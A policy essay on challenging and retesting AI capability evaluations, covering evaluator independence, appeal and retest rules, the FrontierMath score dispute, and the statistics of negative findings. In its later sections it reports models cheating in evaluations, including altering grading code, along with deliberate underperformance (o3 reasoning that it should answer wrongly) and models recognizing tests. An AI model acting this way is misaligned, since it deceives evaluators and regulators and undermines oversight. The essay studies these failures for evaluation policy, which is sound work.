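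METR also made its own estimate, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main calculation gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

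The two sides may be closer than "twice as fast" and "not yet twice as fast" suggest. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the total acceleration is a doubling, the part due to AI is a factor of about 1.8, still below Anthropic's figure of two. A rule that depended on such a number would have to define it much more carefully.

METR's estimate is also not fully independent, because it rests on Anthropic's own capability index. Any error in the company's scores would carry over to the estimate. A shorter assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026) was not fully independent either. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

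Outsiders can't check much of the November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR's unpublished case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but readers have to trust METR on that. In a formal dispute, a tribunal could read the full evidence in private and let each side's experts respond to it.

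### Who controls the report

Anthropic's control over METR's reports has differed from one report to the next. In November it could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that the company could have vetoed their whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and their conclusions did not change, but an athlete would not accept a B analysis that the anti-doping authority could suppress.

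METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them could veto the report, but any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. Silent withdrawal has much the same effect as testing a batch until it passes, because the public sees only the results that the company accepted.

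Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations over terms, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

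The companies disputed parts of this, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts, but does not want to approve whole reports.

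Companies' concern about secrecy is reasonable, but one of Reuters' sources pointed out that the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones that matter for judging risk. One proposal would also stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect secrets, but it would shrink an already small pool of evaluators and make it harder for one team to compare two companies by the same method.

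Payment is another weak point. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI arm Faculty is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc also reports that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, though it accepts free use of the models. It also works with the UK institute and advises the EU's AI Office, so it would have a tie to declare if either were the other side in a dispute.

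Evaluators sometimes need to keep their test tasks secret from the developer. ARC Prize refused to run its private tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under the company's data-retention terms. If a developer stores the traffic sent to its model, it also stores any private tasks in that traffic. Even if nobody trains on those tasks, the evaluator can no longer be sure that they are unseen. A retest rule could require the developer to delete the traffic, or the two sides could run the test on secure hardware.

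Rival developers have the skills and computing power for a retest. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that the two companies discussed testing each other's models. Metal traders also rely on assays by interested parties, but the buyer and seller want opposite results. A rival AI company's bias could favor either outcome, because it might gain if the release is blocked, or might go easy on a company that will soon test its own model. A rival's result would be useful evidence, but it should not settle the dispute.

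### Appeals in the legislative proposals

Anthropic's framework for US legislation (June 2026) includes an appeal but no right to a second test. Every large developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator. If the developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, a government agency could impose fines, bar further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The developer could challenge those measures through expedited judicial review.

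A judge can decide whether the agency followed the law, but would have to rely on experts to decide whether a model can do what the evaluator says it can. The framework has no rule for when two evaluators disagree. Under its literal wording, one adverse evaluation would justify action even if another evaluator had cleared the model. Anthropic worries about the opposite risk, that developers will shop for a lenient evaluator. It suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would also suit a retest.

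OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the two and points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, so a developer would have less need to appeal.

The ARI blueprint goes further towards providing a second measurement. At first the government would do every examination. Once there were enough accredited private examiners, the government and a private examiner chosen by the developer would both examine each area of risk. Later, a second private examiner, assigned by the government, could replace the government. A marked difference between the two examinations would prompt a review. This resembles the metal trade, where both sides measure from the start. But the government would settle the differences, even when it had done one of the examinations itself. Karl Brandstetter faced a similar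 arrangement when the institute that had first faulted his wine also did the deciding analysis.

ARI gives developers no right to request a retest, but it does protect them against a long emergency ban. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Even then, it would lapse after a fixed period if the court had not ruled. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In an ordinary dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, development or release would stop until the two sides had resolved it. ARI sets no deadline for that, so a regulator could keep the work on hold by not acting.

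In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. The five do not include an appeal or a second test. The White House accord that six companies signed in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, so the accord gives nobody the power to block a release and creates no decision to appeal.

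### A blocked release

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can solve at least half of a defined class of cyberattack tasks. An agency tests a new model, with its safeguards removed, on 100 private tasks, and the model solves 60. The developer's own test on 100 other tasks of the same kind gives 44. The agency blocks the release and the developer objects. The seven choices that any retest scheme has to make could be settled like this:

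| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may ask? | The developer, once for each version of the model |
| By when? | Five working days after receiving the agency's records |
| Who pays? | The developer, through a fund that the regulator runs |
| Who tests? | An accredited evaluator drawn by lot, with no recent work for either side |
| What material? | The same weights, confirmed by a hash, on 200 new private tasks |
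| What counts as agreement? | The umpire's score falls on the same side of 50% as the agency's |
| What follows from disagreement? | The umpire's result replaces the agency's |

The records come first because chance alone would rarely produce a 16-point gap. With 100 tasks on each side, it would produce a gap of more than 14 points only about one time in 20. The two harnesses probably differ in an important way, and the experts may find the difference by reading the code, as the American and Singaporean institutes did when their mathematics scores disagreed. If the experts find it, the umpire can use a corrected harness. The umpire should also test the model without its safeguards, as the agency did. If the developer wants credit for better safeguards, it should submit the improved version for a new evaluation.

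The limit of one request matters more than the fee, which would not deter a large developer from asking again.

Suppose the umpire's run gives 106 out of 200, or 53%. The block stands, although the standard error is 3.5 points and a model with a true rate of 47% would reach the 50% threshold about one time in five. Using 800 tasks would halve the standard error but might use up the private tasks. The law could accept the risk of wrongly blocking a model or build an allowance for error into the threshold, as UK law does for mould toxins in rice.

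Allowing five working days to agree on the harness and ten for the test would bring the whole process to about four weeks. Ten days is tight, but METR had the same amount of time with Mythos 5.1. An eleven-week investigation like the one METR did at Anthropic would be far too slow to repeat for every disputed release. If the umpire missed the deadline, the block should lapse unless a court extended it. This rule borrows from ARI's emergency orders and would give the agency a reason to hurry.

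The release should normally wait for the result of the re-evaluation. Let *p* be the chance that the agency is right, *H* the expected harm from four weeks of wrongful release, and *D* the harm from four weeks of needless delay. Waiting is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. If *H* is 20 times *D*, waiting is better whenever the agency has more than a 5% chance of being right. Transport workers and athletes also stand down before anyone tests their second sample, at least for the more serious findings.

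Waiting is most important when a developer plans to publish the weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still switch the model off. In that case, the agency could give vetted customers limited access during the four weeks, which would reduce the harm from a mistaken block.

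## Are findings that a model can and cannot do something equally open to challenge?

Some rules depend on how often a model succeeds, like the imagined law against releasing a model that solves half of a class of cyberattack tasks. Others depend on whether a model can do a dangerous thing at all. Under the second kind of rule, one verified success is enough to refute a finding that a model cannot do something. But no number of failures proves that it cannot, so anyone contesting a finding that it can has to show what was wrong with the success behind that finding.

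### A hundred failures and one success

Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and always fails. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate *p* consistent with this at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which gives 2.95%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks may reveal much less about the whole class of tasks. If the model either always solves a given task or never does, the 100 attempts provide only ten independent results, and the limit is 26%.

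The limit also applies only to the elicitation the evaluator used. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, meaning that it would succeed in 20% of attempts with a good harness. The evaluator also thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault in the harness makes success impossible. After 20 straight failures, the chance that the model has the ability is 9.9%. After a million failures it is still 9.1%, because more attempts with the same harness can't reveal the fault.

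A low success rate may still be dangerous. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 13% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a criminal who can make 500 attempts with it, and can tell when one has worked, will almost certainly succeed.

But people may read too much into a single success. One success in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A single success also doesn't show that the model could do harm outside the test. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR observed that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

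When a rule depends on a success rate, findings that a model can and cannot do something are more equally open to challenge, because a lucky or unlucky choice of tasks can raise or lower the score. But weak elicitation mostly lowers scores, so a low score still needs more checking than a high one.

### Contesting a positive finding

A developer can dispute a finding that a model can do something by arguing that the model had seen the answers, that the grader accepted a wrong answer, that the model cheated or that the evaluator gave it unrealistic help. The log, the full record of what the model did, can often settle such arguments without a new test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from published logs. Some models had found the answers to security puzzles in blog posts, and others had changed the grading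 code to report success.

Cheating is common enough to be a serious ground for challenging a result. UK AISI checked 475 runs of one of its cyber tests for each model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often had not mentioned it in their private reasoning, according to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The institute's staff therefore read the logs before publishing a result, which slows them down.

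Whether the help a model gets in a test is unrealistic depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers to each problem and, in half of the runs, told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmitting raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A developer could fairly object that the feedback is unrealistic here, because nobody marks a researcher's guesses. The same objection would fail if the task were breaking into a computer, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

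### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known challenge to a high score involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3*.

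Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing, and it ran an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch ran 290. The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, a member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had made the released version cheaper and more generally useful than the one it demonstrated in December.

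The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. If the larger set still contained all of the earlier 180 problems, and all 29 correct answers were among them, o3 would have scored only 16% on the earlier set.

Critics also suspected that OpenAI had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the company had access to many of the problems and solutions before the announcement and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. An evaluator should not have to rely on such an agreement, though none of this shows that OpenAI broke it.

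BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December announcement had included a lower score that matched Epoch's, so Epoch's result did not refute OpenAI's. Epoch's 10% was more useful to a customer because it described the model on sale. A safety regulator would have found OpenAI's 25% more useful, provided that no answers had leaked, because it showed what the model could do with more computing power or a better harness.

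Both scores probably also contained errors that neither side knew about. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Contesting a negative finding

A party that doubts a low score can argue that the evaluator stopped the model too early, used a poor harness, counted refusals as failures or marked correct answers wrong. It can also argue that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

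The gain from better elicitation varies enormously between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK institute, tested six models with much larger token limits than evaluators normally allow:

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
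| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On a set of 71 computer-security tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so a model's failure to solve one of those tasks would reflect the token limit as much as the model's ability. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro doesn't prove that models had reached their ceiling there, since a different harness might still help.

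Other faults can matter as much as the token limit. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%, and a scoring bug in METR's tasks that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their own study of a customer-service benchmark, they found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to an underestimate of nearly 50% in how often models completed a task in all five attempts.

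An evaluator can look for such errors before reporting a reassuring result, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether anything could make the results misleading.

METR took the same approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published more detailed figures. Its main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

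| Possible reason for a low result | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None: the main result | Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Faulty tasks | Leave out seven of them | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Harsh treatment of cheating | Count cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Poor harness | Use OpenAI's own Codex harness | Under an hour |
| Too few tokens | Allow 32 million per attempt | Little gain after 5 million |
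| Sandbagging | Read the model's reasoning | No evidence found |

METR considered even 20 hours too low for the kinds of catastrophe it was studying, and none of the alternatives came near that figure, so its conclusion did not depend on getting every detail right. However, METR called its evidence against sandbagging weak, and it had not verified OpenAI's assurances. These included a statement that OpenAI had shared every elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically, and only OpenAI can know whether that is true.

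By June 2026, the same method no longer gave a usable answer. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found a time horizon of about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The treatment of cheating changed the result by a factor of more than 20, compared with 1.4 for the earlier model. A run in which a model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly.

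METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement, citing the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgement is reasonable, but a challenger could not test it by repeating METR's measurements.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records from tests and real use, and asked which were from tests. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

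These results show that models can recognize many tests when asked, but not that they raise the question themselves or act on the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

The evidence on whether noticing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when a model said it was being tested, this had little effect on what it did. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements were associated with safer behavior across models and made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had suggested that GPT-5 was honest partly because it noticed tests, but in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations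 (for OpenAI’s system card)* it withdrew the claim that its data were clear evidence of this.

The effect may also not appear in a model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues suggesting that models may act more safely after training on information about evaluations, even if they never mention being tested.

Most of this research concerns how safely models behave, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they hide abilities, but there are a few direct signs. Kirgis and colleagues quote a record in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because a very good score would bring a penalty. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes a passage in which Anthropic reports finding no explicit sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.6 but warns that a subtle kind "could easily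 go undetected".

If a model underperforms whenever it recognizes a test, a second evaluator with an equally recognizable test will get the same low score. Changing the method would help more. Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires the model's weights, so a right to retest through an API would not be enough.

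Evaluators can also check whether they would notice sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform in tests, and a blue team had to identify which ones. This is like sending a laboratory samples whose contents the sender already knows. A regulator could require evaluators to take part in such an exercise before it accepts their negative findings. However, a model trained to sandbag may be easier or harder to catch than one that starts doing so by itself.

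Sometimes an evaluator should report no result. Apollo declined to issue an assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognize its tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for treating this as a procedural footnote. The criticism is fair if anyone took the missing assessment as reassurance. US transport employers can't treat an unreadable urine specimen as a negative test, and a regulator could similarly require a different test when an evaluator can't trust its own.

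### Who wants a retest?

A developer gains by overturning a finding that its model is dangerous, because the finding may delay a release. It also gains by overturning a low score on a benchmark that customers follow, as OpenAI tried to do in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute. The same company may therefore argue that one evaluator tried too hard to bring out its model's abilities and that another did not try hard enough.

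Published comparisons can change quickly even without a formal dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) tracked the figures in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. On one evaluation, the score for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78% in under three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also lost 2.5 points and regained them, so the changes did not simply favor the company. OpenAI said it was normal to adjust figures between a draft and the final version.

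Customers and rivals have a reason to check a model's high scores, and they can do so through its API once it is on sale. Hardly anyone has both the access and the motive to contest a reassuring finding that a model cannot do something. The developer has full access but does not want to overturn a finding that lets it release the model. A rival might want to, but it can test only the public version, with its safeguards in place.

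An outside evaluator may have the skill and the access, but it often depends on the developer for them. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions, under an agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

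### Three designs for a right to challenge

A legislator could let only developers contest findings, give regulators the same right, or treat every negative as provisional. To compare these designs, suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, of which 50 have a dangerous ability. The standard test misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Errors are independent, every developer of a flagged model contests the finding, and the finding stands only if a second standard test confirms it. A regulator that may contest negatives picks 100 models, including half of those the first test missed. These numbers are invented, but they show the trade-offs:

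| Design | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right to challenge | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| Developer only | 18 | 2 | About 90 |
| Developer and regulator | 14 | 7 | About 190 |
| Developer only, then a better test of every cleared model | 1 | 50 | About 1,050 |
| Broad first test, then the standard test | 12 | 14 | About 330 |

**A right for the developer only** costs little and protects the party that suffers directly from a mistake. In the example, it clears nearly all the harmless models, but also eight dangerous ones that the first test had caught. A better rule would require the developer to show a defect in the evidence, such as a leaked answer. If the question is whether the model can do the task at all, a genuine success in the logs should still count even if an umpire fails to repeat it.

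Giving the regulator equal rights to challenge findings would catch some of the missed models. A regulator could use repeated challenges to delay a company it dislikes, so it too should have only one challenge per finding. A regulator that ran the first test also has little reason to contest its own reassuring result, so the right would be more useful if another national institute could exercise it too. Even then, half of the missed models in the example would never get a second test, and an institute with the same elicitation methods would probably miss some of the others again.

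A finding that a model cannot do something can be treated as provisional and reopened when methods improve, much as sports bodies re-analyse stored samples. In 2024, UK AISI listed events that could justify testing a model again, including new tools, the option for customers to train the model further, and the release of better agent software by other people.

The burden of retesting is a serious objection. In the example, a better test that misses only 5% of dangerous models finds 17 of the 18 still undetected, but it requires almost 1,000 extra tests. It also wrongly flags 47 harmless models, whose developers would then want to challenge those findings. Reading the logs of every apparent success would remove many of the false alarms but cause further delay.

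Evaluators already save effort by retesting selectively. When Epoch raised its token limit for FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025, it reran only some recent, high-performing models. This is sensible for a ranking, because few people care about the exact score of an old model. A safety regulator should be more careful, since a model that did badly because of a poor harness would never qualify for the rerun.

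Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed another way to save resources. Companies would first run a fast, automated test that covered many dangers and was "biased towards avoiding false negatives". If it found a possible problem, a slower test would follow, probably with experts trying to bring out the dangerous ability. The last row of the table assumes that the first test misses 5% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones.

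The proposal reduces the burden on developers of harmless models, since about two-thirds of models need no second test. Its weakness is that only a positive result leads to further testing. The automated first test is likely to have the poorest elicitation, and the developer runs it, so a mistaken negative would be easy to make and hard for anyone else to notice. To compensate, the first test could also flag models that make partial progress or succeed on an easier version of the task. A regulator could also have the experts test a random sample of the models that tested negative, to estimate how many dangerous ones the first test misses.

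All of these designs need a stopping point. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once further runs would add little precision. This saves computing but doesn't show whether a different harness would succeed. For provisional negatives, the rule could be to reopen a finding only after a new method has raised scores on similar public tasks by, say, five points. The larger token limits would have met that condition for FrontierMath but not for SWE-Bench Pro. Once a developer withdraws a model from its servers and secures or deletes the weights, there is little reason to test it again. If the weights have been published, other people still have copies, so a negative finding may need reopening for as long as anyone can run the model.
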